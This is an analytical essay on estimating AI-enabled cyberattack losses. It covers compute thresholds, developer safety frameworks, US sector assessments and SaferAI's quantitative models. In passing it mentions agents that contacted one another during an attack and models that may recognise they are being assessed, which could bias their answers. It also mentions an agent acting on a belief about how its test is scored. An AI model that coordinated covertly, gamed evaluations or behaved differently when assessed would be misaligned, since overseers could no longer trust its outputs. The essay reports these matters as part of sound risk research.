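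In this analysis, computing power is part of the threat because it helps determine what an attacker can do. It is also a vulnerability, because an army that rents cloud computing can lose it when someone cuts a cable or strikes a data centre. Governments can also use it as a means of control, because restrictions on advanced chips can limit who trains powerful models. More data centres might therefore increase the threat but also reduce the vulnerability if they were spread across different places.

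Connectivity appears mainly as the way harm spreads. A shorter briefing, FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, describes how even a limited cyber incident can cascade through connected systems and disrupt critical infrastructure. The longer report also uses normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents should be expected in some complex systems because failures spread faster than operators can diagnose them. Perrow calls this tight coupling. It is different from having many links, since a factory with one supplier and no spare stock is tightly coupled through a single link.

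Uneven regulation gets the least attention of the three factors. The report mentions fragmented governance as one of several conditions that make it hard to run AI systems as reliably as aircraft carriers or nuclear plants.

The federation warns that the three terms are not always independent, and connections are one reason. Suppose an attacker makes one attempt on each of two companies. A small shop has a 1% chance of being breached and would lose $100,000. A software supplier with many customers has a 9% chance, because it has more ways in, and a breach there would cost $1.9 million. The average chance is 5% and the average cost of a breach is $1 million, which multiply to $50,000 per attempt. But the actual average loss is (0.01 × $100,000 + 0.09 × $1.9 million) / 2 = $86,000 per attempt. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because the company that is more likely to be breached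 would also lose more.

### Measuring compute without measuring risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the most data on compute. It estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its forecasts of growth by 2030 are inconsistent. A summary box says that training compute could grow 125-fold, while the text of the same chapter gives about 3,000-fold if the current trend continues. At fivefold growth a year, compute would grow 125-fold in three years (5³) and 3,125-fold in five (5⁵). Compute is the easiest of the three factors to measure, so a 25-fold gap between two forecasts of it is a reason for caution about any forecast of risk.

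The report does not convert either figure into a level of risk, and it explains why that would be difficult. More compute usually improves a model's test results, but test results do not reliably predict what the model will do in the world.

On connectivity, the report adds that using models from different developers may not avoid common dependence, because the models seem to process information in similar ways and may therefore share weaknesses. If two models each have a 1% chance of a serious flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both models have one is 0.01%. If half of each model's risk comes from shared flaws, the chance is about 0.5%, or 50 times higher. A company that keeps a second AI supplier as a backup may therefore be less safe than it thinks.

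The report lists regulatory arbitrage and governments' unequal capacity to enforce rules among the problems that countries find harder to address without international coordination. It also notes that coordination can limit regulatory experiments, and it does not estimate the size of either effect.

NIST's framework defines risk by the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences, but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. An appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software mentions the computing power used to develop AI because of its effect on the environment. The framework's list of possible harms touches on connectivity by including harm to supply chains and the global financial system. On regulation, NIST asks organisations to understand the laws that apply to them.

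These omissions make sense for the framework's users, since a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool cannot influence the world's supply of chips or another country's laws. But a hundred hospitals could each follow the framework carefully and still all depend on the same model, which no single hospital's assessment would show. NIST acknowledged this kind of risk in its 2024 companion document on generative AI, which mentions the "algorithmic monocultures" that arise when many organisations use the same model.

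### Developers' capability thresholds

Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most of these frameworks use "if-then" commitments, in which the company adds certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model's hacking ability counts as "High" if the model could automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it releases the model. At the next level, "Critical", it must also have them during development.

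Testing for a capability directly is better than guessing it from training compute, but the result still depends on how much compute the test uses. If a company's threshold were a 20% success rate, AISI's hypothetical model would fall below it with 2 million tokens and exceed it with 50 million. A company that tests with few tokens could conclude in good faith that its model is below the threshold, when a patient attacker using more tokens would find it well above.

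Two companies have also used compute to decide when to test their models. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests whenever effective compute had grown sixfold. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a company on that trend would reach a fourfold increase in about six months and a sixfold increase in about eight. Both companies have since revised their frameworks. In May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists listed version 3.2 of Anthropic's and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's.

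The thresholds mostly describe what one model can do and take little account of how many organisations depend on it, or what a thousand copies could do if they found a way to communicate. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, can better accommodate such conditions. Its first version, from 2025, analysed each risk by the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) dates the second version to July 2026.

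OpenAI's framework accounts for uneven standards by allowing the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is somewhat reasonable, because withholding a capability protects few people if it is available elsewhere. But if every developer reasoned this way, the weakest-link problem would recur, because the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them.

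### The EU's threshold and its exceptions

Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead uses "systemic risk" for risks, such as job losses, that result from the widespread use of AI.

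A common approximation for the training compute of a language model is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data also counts toward the threshold under Recital 111 of the Act.

The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size. Otherwise, it must evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

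The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
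- the model's reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This threshold is the closest that any of the six frameworks comes to measuring common dependence. It counts users but doesn't measure how easily they could switch, which mattered in NotPetya, where the losses fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers. Losing a model with 12,000 business users who all have a backup may do less harm than losing one that 3,000 hospitals cannot work without. The count can also miss people who download an open-weight model, because they may not register with anyone. Reaching the threshold does not impose any duties until the Commission designates the model.

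The Code of Practice covers computing power and connectivity in more detail, but not uneven regulation. It groups the sources of systemic risk into a model's capabilities, tendencies and circumstances. The circumstances include access to tools and computing power, the ability to run at large scale, the number of users, and interactions with other AI systems. They also include the offence–defence balance, which in the Code covers the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model. These attributes are close to the first two terms of the loss formula.

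Companies that sign the Code agree to consider these sources and then estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may give the estimate in words. A company could therefore recognise that its agents had tools, ran in thousands of copies and could contact one another, as at Hugging Face, and still rate the risk "moderate". The Code does not specify how much any of these features should raise the estimate.

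### How well training compute tracks risk

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a crude first filter. Compute is correlated with capability, developers can calculate it before training, and outsiders such as cloud providers can help check it. Using compute as the filter also spares small developers. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed needs about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, which would cost around $14 million at $2 an hour. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one model.

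Heim and Koessler do not think compute should decide which safeguards a model needs. Suppose developers release 200 general-purpose models in a year, 10 of them dangerous, and a threshold selects 30 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. If the regulator uses the threshold only as a filter, it can examine 30 models instead of 200, and the 22 harmless ones face only an examination. If the threshold alone determined the safeguards, those 22 would need expensive protections and the 2 dangerous models it missed would need none.

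Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or so earlier. Hooker's examples include Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024), which beat Falcon 180B (2023). By the formula above, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train and Falcon about 4 × 10²⁴, more than five times as many. Hooker suggests thresholds that change as the field does, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

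Neither paper supports using a fixed amount of compute to determine safeguards, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They differ mainly on how much a threshold misses, which depends on what it is meant to catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. The table starts with a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations to train, and compares the decline in compute needed for it with the growth of the largest training runs.

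| Years later | Same capability, if needs halve each year | Same capability, if needs fall sixfold each year | Largest training run, at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

A regulator has to lower the threshold each year to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability, but raise it to cover only the most advanced models. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising it, because it refers to the most advanced models, but a criminal can do as much harm with a given capability after more advanced models appear. The Commission can amend the threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware, but no single threshold can serve both purposes.

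A fixed compute threshold covers more and more models over time. When EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ floating-point operations in December 2023, hardly any models were above it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30.

A training-compute threshold therefore tracks the performance effect, in which large budgets buy new capabilities, but misses much of the access effect, in which old capabilities become cheap. The fraud and disinformation campaigns in Puri's work needed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Training even a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes only about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold.

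Distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes this problem worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. The Act counts the computation used to generate such examples, but generating 1,000 of them takes almost no computation.

Training compute also excludes the computing used to run the model. In AISI's tests, the same model could complete much longer tasks with a larger token budget. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so processing 50 million tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 10¹⁹ operations. The Act would not count these operations toward the EU's threshold, and they equal only a millionth of it.

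A threshold for inference compute would not solve the problem, because most of the inference on a popular model is harmless conversation and a developer cannot know in advance how much compute any one user will use. Requiring capability tests with large token budgets would be more useful. Training compute is a poor estimate of how much risk a finished model poses, but it is still a sensible way to choose which developers to examine first, partly because a regulator can apply it before there is a model to test.

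### What the US sector assessments left out

The US government has tried to assess AI risk for each part of the country's critical infrastructure, such as water, energy and hospitals. A 2023 executive order gave nine federal agencies 90 days to produce the first assessments. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed all 17 assessments.

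| Step | Fully done | Partly done | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify risks, including their likelihood | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match those measures to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

A sixth step was to evaluate the level of risk by combining an event's likelihood with the harm it would do. None of the 17 assessments did this, and only one gave any likelihoods.

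Without likelihoods, an agency cannot tell which risk to address first. Suppose a water company faces a $50 million accident with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year and a $1 million fraud with a 1-in-10 chance. The accident would do 50 times as much damage, but its expected loss is $50,000 a year, compared with $100,000 for the fraud. This helps explain why the agencies could list many protective measures but could not fully match them to risks.

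The agencies blamed the gaps in their first AI risk assessments on the short deadline and a lack of data on how their sectors used AI. GAO also blamed the guidance, in which DHS had not asked agencies to estimate how likely each risk was. The cybersecurity agency CISA issued a better template in August 2024, with sections on vulnerabilities and on risks that cross sectors, but it still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS agreed to fill that gap and planned to issue further guidance by the end of March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that required the assessments, days before the second round was due.

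Assessing one sector at a time also makes shared dependence hard to see. If banks, hospitals and power companies all rely on the same AI model, each sector's assessors might rate the model's failure as manageable because they assume that the other sectors are still working. CISA compared the 17 assessments to find patterns across sectors, but it could not add up the levels of risk because nobody had estimated them. Its officials told GAO that they had little historical data to work from and that this might not change. Numerical models such as those of SaferAI, a French non-profit, have to rely partly on expert judgement for the same reason.

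## Estimating the combined effect in numbers

SaferAI asked experts to estimate the likelihoods that the US agencies left out. In December 2025 it published estimates of the expected annual loss from each of nine kinds of cyberattack, with and without AI. SaferAI calculates these losses by multiplying the same four terms as the loss formula, so its results are evidence about which terms AI increases.

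### From a scenario to an expected loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Existing lists of all three yield 560 combinations. SaferAI kept nine, favouring attacks that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI. The nine range from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. Two involve ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, with one scenario for small companies and one for large companies.

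The second step splits each scenario into the four terms of the loss formula. SaferAI divides the chance of success further, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. Typical tactics are getting into a network, gaining an administrator's rights (privilege escalation) and moving on to other machines (lateral movement). An attack succeeds only if every step does, so

chance of success = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

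where each *p* is the chance of completing a step after completing the one before. Suppose an attack has five steps with a 50% chance each, so that it succeeds 3.1% of the time. If AI raises every step to 60%, the attack succeeds 7.8% of the time. Getting a fifth better at each step makes the whole attack two and a half times as likely to work.

SaferAI then uses mostly pre-2024 data to estimate a baseline, the value of each term when attackers do not use AI. An outside expert reviews the figures. To test this review, SaferAI gave one expert a scenario with 12 probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with their explanations. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that the review can catch gross errors, though the test involved only one reviewer and one scenario.

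The fourth step is to choose indicators, which are measurable signs of how much an AI model could help an attacker. SaferAI used scores on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

Nobody has data linking benchmark scores to quantities such as the number of ransomware gangs, so the fifth step relies on experts. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They typically estimated how likely a given attacker would be to complete a given step with an AI model that could solve tasks up to a stated difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again, a procedure known as a Delphi study.

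One scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. SaferAI therefore used human experts only for the scenario about ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts.

The last step combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. The annual loss depends on the steps of the attack and the other terms, which in turn depend on the benchmark scores. A computer picks one expert, draws a random value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and calculates the loss. Repeating this many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, shows how likely different losses are, given the experts' uncertainty.

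Multiplying everyone's best guesses would usually give too low a figure, though it would be simpler. For damage and other quantities with no upper limit, SaferAI uses a curve with a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*, whose average is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6. If damage is most likely to be $200,000 but could be anything from $100,000 to $1.5 million, the average is $400,000, twice the most likely value.

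### Results for nine attacks

SaferAI compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. One was the best available in autumn 2025, when the leading scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The other was a hypothetical model able to solve the hardest tasks on both benchmarks.

With the AI of autumn 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in phishing by hobbyists. They fell for ransomware against large companies and for state espionage, where the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would mislead or hinder skilled attackers. SaferAI also traced the falls to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. This removed some of the very high values and so lowered the average.

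The espionage result in particular is hard to believe. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recounts an investigation, published by Anthropic in November 2025, which found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work in a large espionage campaign. This does not show that AI made the group more successful, but the group is unlikely to have given AI most of the work if it hindered the campaign.

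No single term accounted for most of the change across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts expected attackers to run short of infrastructure or to worry about getting caught. This is surprising given Brundage and colleagues' idea of scalability, which suggests that AI affects risk mainly by letting each attacker do more.

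The human experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, and their disagreement over these quantities widened as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a damage estimate has no upper limit. But cheap computing power and dense connections are supposed to raise the number of attackers and the damage per success, so the estimates are least reliable for the quantities that matter most to the argument.

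SaferAI compared human experts with simulated ones on the one scenario that both had estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. When SaferAI multiplied the estimates together, the increase in risk based on the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times the simulated one. If the human experts were more accurate, the results for the other eight scenarios, which relied on simulated experts, may be far too low.

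Asking an AI model how dangerous AI models are is also somewhat circular. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that more capable models may recognise that they are part of a risk assessment, which could bias their answers. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and several of SaferAI's own staff co-wrote it.

SaferAI's own summary of the project, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, advises against using the estimates directly for decisions without further validation, and says that nobody had yet checked them against real incidents. The estimates are also becoming outdated. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber task that models can complete would have doubled about three times since SaferAI ran its simulations.

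### Connectivity and regulation in the models

Benchmark scores are the only inputs that change in SaferAI's models. Growth in computing power can affect the models' estimates indirectly by raising those scores, but the models have no separate setting for how many tokens an attacker can afford.

The models have no variable for connectivity, so a user cannot double the links between companies and see how the loss changes. The experts may still have had well-connected victims in mind when they estimated damage. The lateral-movement step is the closest the models come to representing connectivity. In the scenario that people estimated, privilege escalation was a greater obstacle than lateral movement for attackers without AI, and the order reversed with the AI of autumn 2025. If that is right, the layout of a victim's network matters more as AI improves, because it determines how hard lateral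 movement is.

SaferAI also does not include regulation as a variable. It assumes that attackers can fully use an AI model's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they run an open-weight model. It suggests that later versions could multiply the result by the probability of getting such access. A law that required developers to improve their safeguards could then lower that probability, and a country without such a law could raise it.

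SaferAI's results therefore cover only how one cause, AI capability, affects four terms. They cannot show whether computing power, connectivity and uneven rules worsen one another's effects.

### Do the three conditions compound?

The $10 million example can at least show how these effects would compound. Suppose that growth in computing power increases the number of criminal groups by half and raises their chance of success from 2% to 3%. Suppose also that denser connections double the damage per success, and that weak rules in some countries increase the number of groups by a fifth. These changes are all invented, and each group still makes 10 attempts a year.

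| Change | Groups | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2% | $500,000 | $10 million |
| Computing power only | 150 | 3% | $500,000 | $22.5 million |
| Connectivity only | 100 | 2% | $1 million | $20 million |
| Weak rules only | 120 | 2% | $500,000 | $12 million |
| All three | 180 | 3% | $1 million | $54 million |

Adding the separate increases of $12.5 million, $10 million and $2 million to the original $10 million gives $34.5 million, which is $19.5 million less than the combined loss. Of that difference, $12.5 million comes from computing power and connectivity acting together, and the remaining $7 million comes from weak rules acting with one or both of them.

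There is no obvious way to divide the extra loss among the conditions. SaferAI has the same problem with its four terms and solves it with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result fairly. When the terms multiply, the shares can be calculated by comparing logarithms. In the example, computing power multiplies the loss by 2.25, connectivity by 2 and weak rules by 1.2. Their logarithms are 0.81, 0.69 and 0.18, so computing power accounts for 48% of the change, connectivity for 41% and weak rules for 11%.

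The fifth premise, that the effects compound, is therefore true in the weak sense if each condition has an effect and they raise different terms of the formula. The strong sense, in which one condition increases the effect of another, needs a separate test. For computing power and connectivity, one could calculate

interaction = (loss with both × loss with neither) / (loss with computing power only × loss with connectivity only)

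In the example, the loss with both is $45 million, and 45 × 10 / (22.5 × 20) = 1. A result of 1 means the two effects simply multiply. If the loss with both were $60 million, the interaction would be 1.33, and connectivity would make computing power more harmful. A result below 1 would mean the effects of the two conditions partly overlap.

Measuring the combined effect would require data on the losses of well-connected and poorly connected organisations, before and after attackers gained better AI. Nobody appears to have collected such data. The attack on Hugging Face by linked agents is probably the best candidate for an example of strong compounding, but it has no comparison group.

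Conditions can also overlap by bringing in the same groups. In the example, cheap computing power brings in 50 new groups, and weak rules bring in 20 on their own or 30 when computing power is also cheap. If those 30 are among the 50 that would have started anyway, there would be 150 groups instead of 180, and the combined loss would be $45 million.

Errors compound too. Suppose each of the four terms behind the $54 million could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the comparable range for the total is a factor of four either way, from $13.5 million to $216 million. If they all go the same way, the range is a factor of 16 either way, from about $3.4 million to $864 million. Murray and colleagues identify one source of errors that go the same way. If testers fail to bring out everything a model can do, every estimate that depends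 on the test scores will be too low.

### When averages mislead

Multiplying averages understated the loss for the small shop and the software supplier, but it can also overstate a loss. Suppose that half the attempts in the $10 million example are against large firms, where they succeed 1% of the time and do $900,000 of damage, and half are against small firms, where they succeed 3% of the time and do $100,000. The averages are still 2% and $500,000, which multiply to $10,000 per attempt. But the true average is

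(1% × $900,000 + 3% × $100,000) / 2 = $6,000

With 1,000 attempts a year, the expected loss is $6 million instead of $10 million. The general rule is

average loss per attempt = average chance of success × average damage + covariance

where the covariance measures how the two terms vary together. Here it is −$4,000, because the firms that are easier to break into have less to lose. For the shop and the supplier it was positive, because the easier target was also the more expensive one.

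The same problem affects estimates of change. In each of the last three rows of the table below, AI raises the average chance of success from 2% to 3%, as computing power did in the $54 million example.

| | Success against large firms | Success against small firms | Average loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1% | 3% | $6,000 |
| AI helps only against small firms | 1% | 5% | $7,000 |
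| AI helps equally, in proportion | 1.5% | 4.5% | $9,000 |
| AI helps only against large firms | 3% | 3% | $15,000 |

The loss rises by 17% in one case and by 150% in another, so an average success rate is a poor guide to losses unless we know whose defences are failing. SaferAI partly avoids this problem by modelling small and large targets separately. In its ransomware models, more attackers target small companies, but the number attacking large ones increases little.

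Insurance data show a similar pattern. Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) found that claims from mid-sized and large businesses were the least frequent in five years, but the average claim was getting more expensive. Among smaller businesses, both the frequency and the cost of claims rose sharply. One insurer's customers may not be typical, and the figures do not isolate the effect of AI. But they show that the terms of the formula can move in opposite directions for one group of victims and together for another.

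Some of the terms still depend on each other after the targets are split. Suppose an attempt costs a gang $6,000 in labour and equipment, and a success brings in $250,000. At a 2% chance of success, an attempt brings in $5,000 on average, so the gang loses money, but at 3% it brings in $7,500 and the gang makes a profit. A small improvement in the chance of success could therefore attract many new gangs at once. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure this relationship, although one would expect more attackers when attacks work more often.

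Measuring all such relationships would be a lot of work. A model with *n* terms has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the four-term loss formula has 6 and a model with ten terms has 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume the terms are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. SaferAI accounts for some of this dependence by making each step depend on the one before. It could also link terms with copulas, functions that make random draws rise and fall together, but the experts would then have to estimate the strength of every link.

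### Limited targets and defenders who respond

The $54 million figure implies 1,800 attempts and 54 successes a year, at $1 million each. If only 40 companies are both weak enough to break into and worth robbing, and each can suffer only one such attack a year, the loss cannot exceed $40 million. Additional attackers would then compete for the same victims. The other terms also have limits. The chance of success cannot exceed 100%, and the loss from one attack cannot be much more than the company is worth unless the harm spreads to its customers.

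Defenders are also likely to react when losses increase fivefold. If they only stopped attackers from getting better, keeping the chance of success at 2%, the combined loss would be $36 million, close to the sum of the separate effects. If they halved the chance of success from 3% to 1.5%, the loss would be $27 million. To get back to $10 million, they would have to cut it to about 0.56%. These reductions would also cost money. If halving the chance of success cost companies $20 million a year, the total cost of crime and defence would be $47 million, only slightly below the $54 million they would lose without reacting.

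SaferAI holds defences constant because attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. This is reasonable for a short forecast, but it makes longer forecasts less reliable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley, proposes a Bayesian network that includes defensive measures as variables. The arrows in an ordinary Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so the network can show that better defences reduce losses, but not also that heavy losses lead companies to improve their defences. Jackson and colleagues mention repeating the network for successive periods, so that this year's losses affect next year's defences, but each period adds more quantities to estimate.

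Averages also hide the rare disasters that matter most when estimating the effect of connectivity. SaferAI's experts estimate how uncertain they are about the average damage, not how much damage varies between attacks. Murray and colleagues say that this probably understates total damage when a few attacks cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling such attacks separately. An attack on a shared supplier is this kind of event, so a model based mainly on typical victims could leave out much of the risk that connectivity adds.

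### Attackers who adapt

Well before anyone applied the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence to AI, Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that it fails to adjust for correlations, that the resulting risk estimates cannot simply be added up, and that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous. Cox also objected that ranking risks does not tell anyone how to spend money on defence. For example, a $10 million risk may be very expensive to reduce, while a few thousand dollars could eliminate a $2 million one.

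Multiplying averages can even rank risks in the wrong order when the factors are correlated, as Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. The large and small firms above lose an average of $6,000 per attempt, but multiplying their averages gives $10,000. If every attempt in another industry has a 2% chance of success and would do $400,000 of damage, the average loss there is $8,000. An analyst who multiplied averages would protect the large and small firms first, although the other industry loses more per attempt.

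Cox's most serious criticism is that attackers adapt. Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist may respond to the risk assessment. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns of the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The attacker therefore chooses the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong.

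Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill 1 million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, reducing its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing the death toll of either to 200,000. The table gives the average number of lives each choice saves. The 480,000 figure is calculated from Brown and Cox's assumptions.

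| Defence | Attacker cannot investigate first | Attacker can find out whether B will work |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Light protection against both | 480,000 | 576,000 |

Without research, the attacker chooses B, so the defender should concentrate on B. With research, there is a 40% chance that the attacker discovers B would fail and switches to A, so it is better to protect against both. The defender's original probabilities were correct in both cases, but the attacker did not act on them.

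This objection probably applies more strongly to cyberattacks that use AI, because an AI agent can investigate many targets with little effort before an attack begins. The average chance of success across all companies then matters less than how vulnerable the company the agent finds is. More computing power could raise the success rate by improving the choice of victim, even if no company's defences became weaker. But better information can also help the defender. If the attacker in the example could investigate both A and B, there would be a 28% chance that the attacker would find that neither would work and so would not attack.

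Cox proposes a two-level model instead. Defenders work out the attacker's best response to each defence they could afford, then choose the defence that has the best outcome after the attacker responds. When defenders do not know what attackers know, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the least bad worst case. In the example, light protection against both A and B limits deaths to 200,000, while heavy protection against B still allows 1 million if the attacker turns to A. Two-level models are harder to build and require assumptions about what attackers want. A ransomware gang's goals are easier to guess than those of an AI agent acting on a mistaken belief about how its test is scored.

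### Why write the numbers down?

SaferAI's main reply to such criticism is that explicit numbers show where people disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may mean very different things. If one expects 120 criminal groups and the other expects 1,000, they can discuss that number and look for evidence. Predictions in numbers can also be checked against what happens. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears in the yearly figures, somebody has to review the model. One of their models predicts a substantial rise in double-extortion attacks per gang, in which gangs both lock and steal a victim's files, once AI can solve all of BountyBench. The rise should be large enough for security companies to notice.

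*Quantitative AI risk assessment* cites a precedent from nuclear power. In 1975, a US government study made the first systematic estimates of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the figures, and the nuclear regulator partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures on which regulators had concentrated, and the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with much the same kind of minor event. The structure of the estimate was useful even though its numbers were doubtful. The precedent is weaker for deliberate attacks, because attackers, unlike reactors, can change their behaviour in response to a published estimate.

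A commenter on SaferAI's post raised a different objection, arguing that it would be better to ask experts directly how much annual damage they expect. Experts could then allow for attackers rushing into a profitable crime and defenders reacting to their losses, which the models leave out. The commenter added that if experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, a model built from the steps hides their disagreement. SaferAI conceded that the biggest drawback of its models was probably that they are static, but replied that experts who answer a broad question may each be imagining a different scenario. It said it would like to collect both kinds of estimate and compare them.

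That comparison would be useful because neither approach has a record of accurate forecasts for AI-enabled attacks. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do, and checking where the results differ. They also note that many current models may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a small share of the possible attacks. Governments can use a lower bound to help choose between remedies, but not to conclude that a risk is small enough to accept.

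When choosing between remedies, agreement between models on how to rank them may matter more than accurate dollar estimates. Suppose one model puts the combined loss at $54 million, and another puts it at $5.4 million because it assumes a tenth of the damage per successful attack. In both, halving the damage per success reduces the loss by 50%, and arresting a fifth of the attack groups reduces it by 20%. But the ranking still depends on how attackers respond. If groups that earn half as much per success make twice as many attempts to keep up their income, halving the damage saves nothing, and the arrests would have been the better choice.
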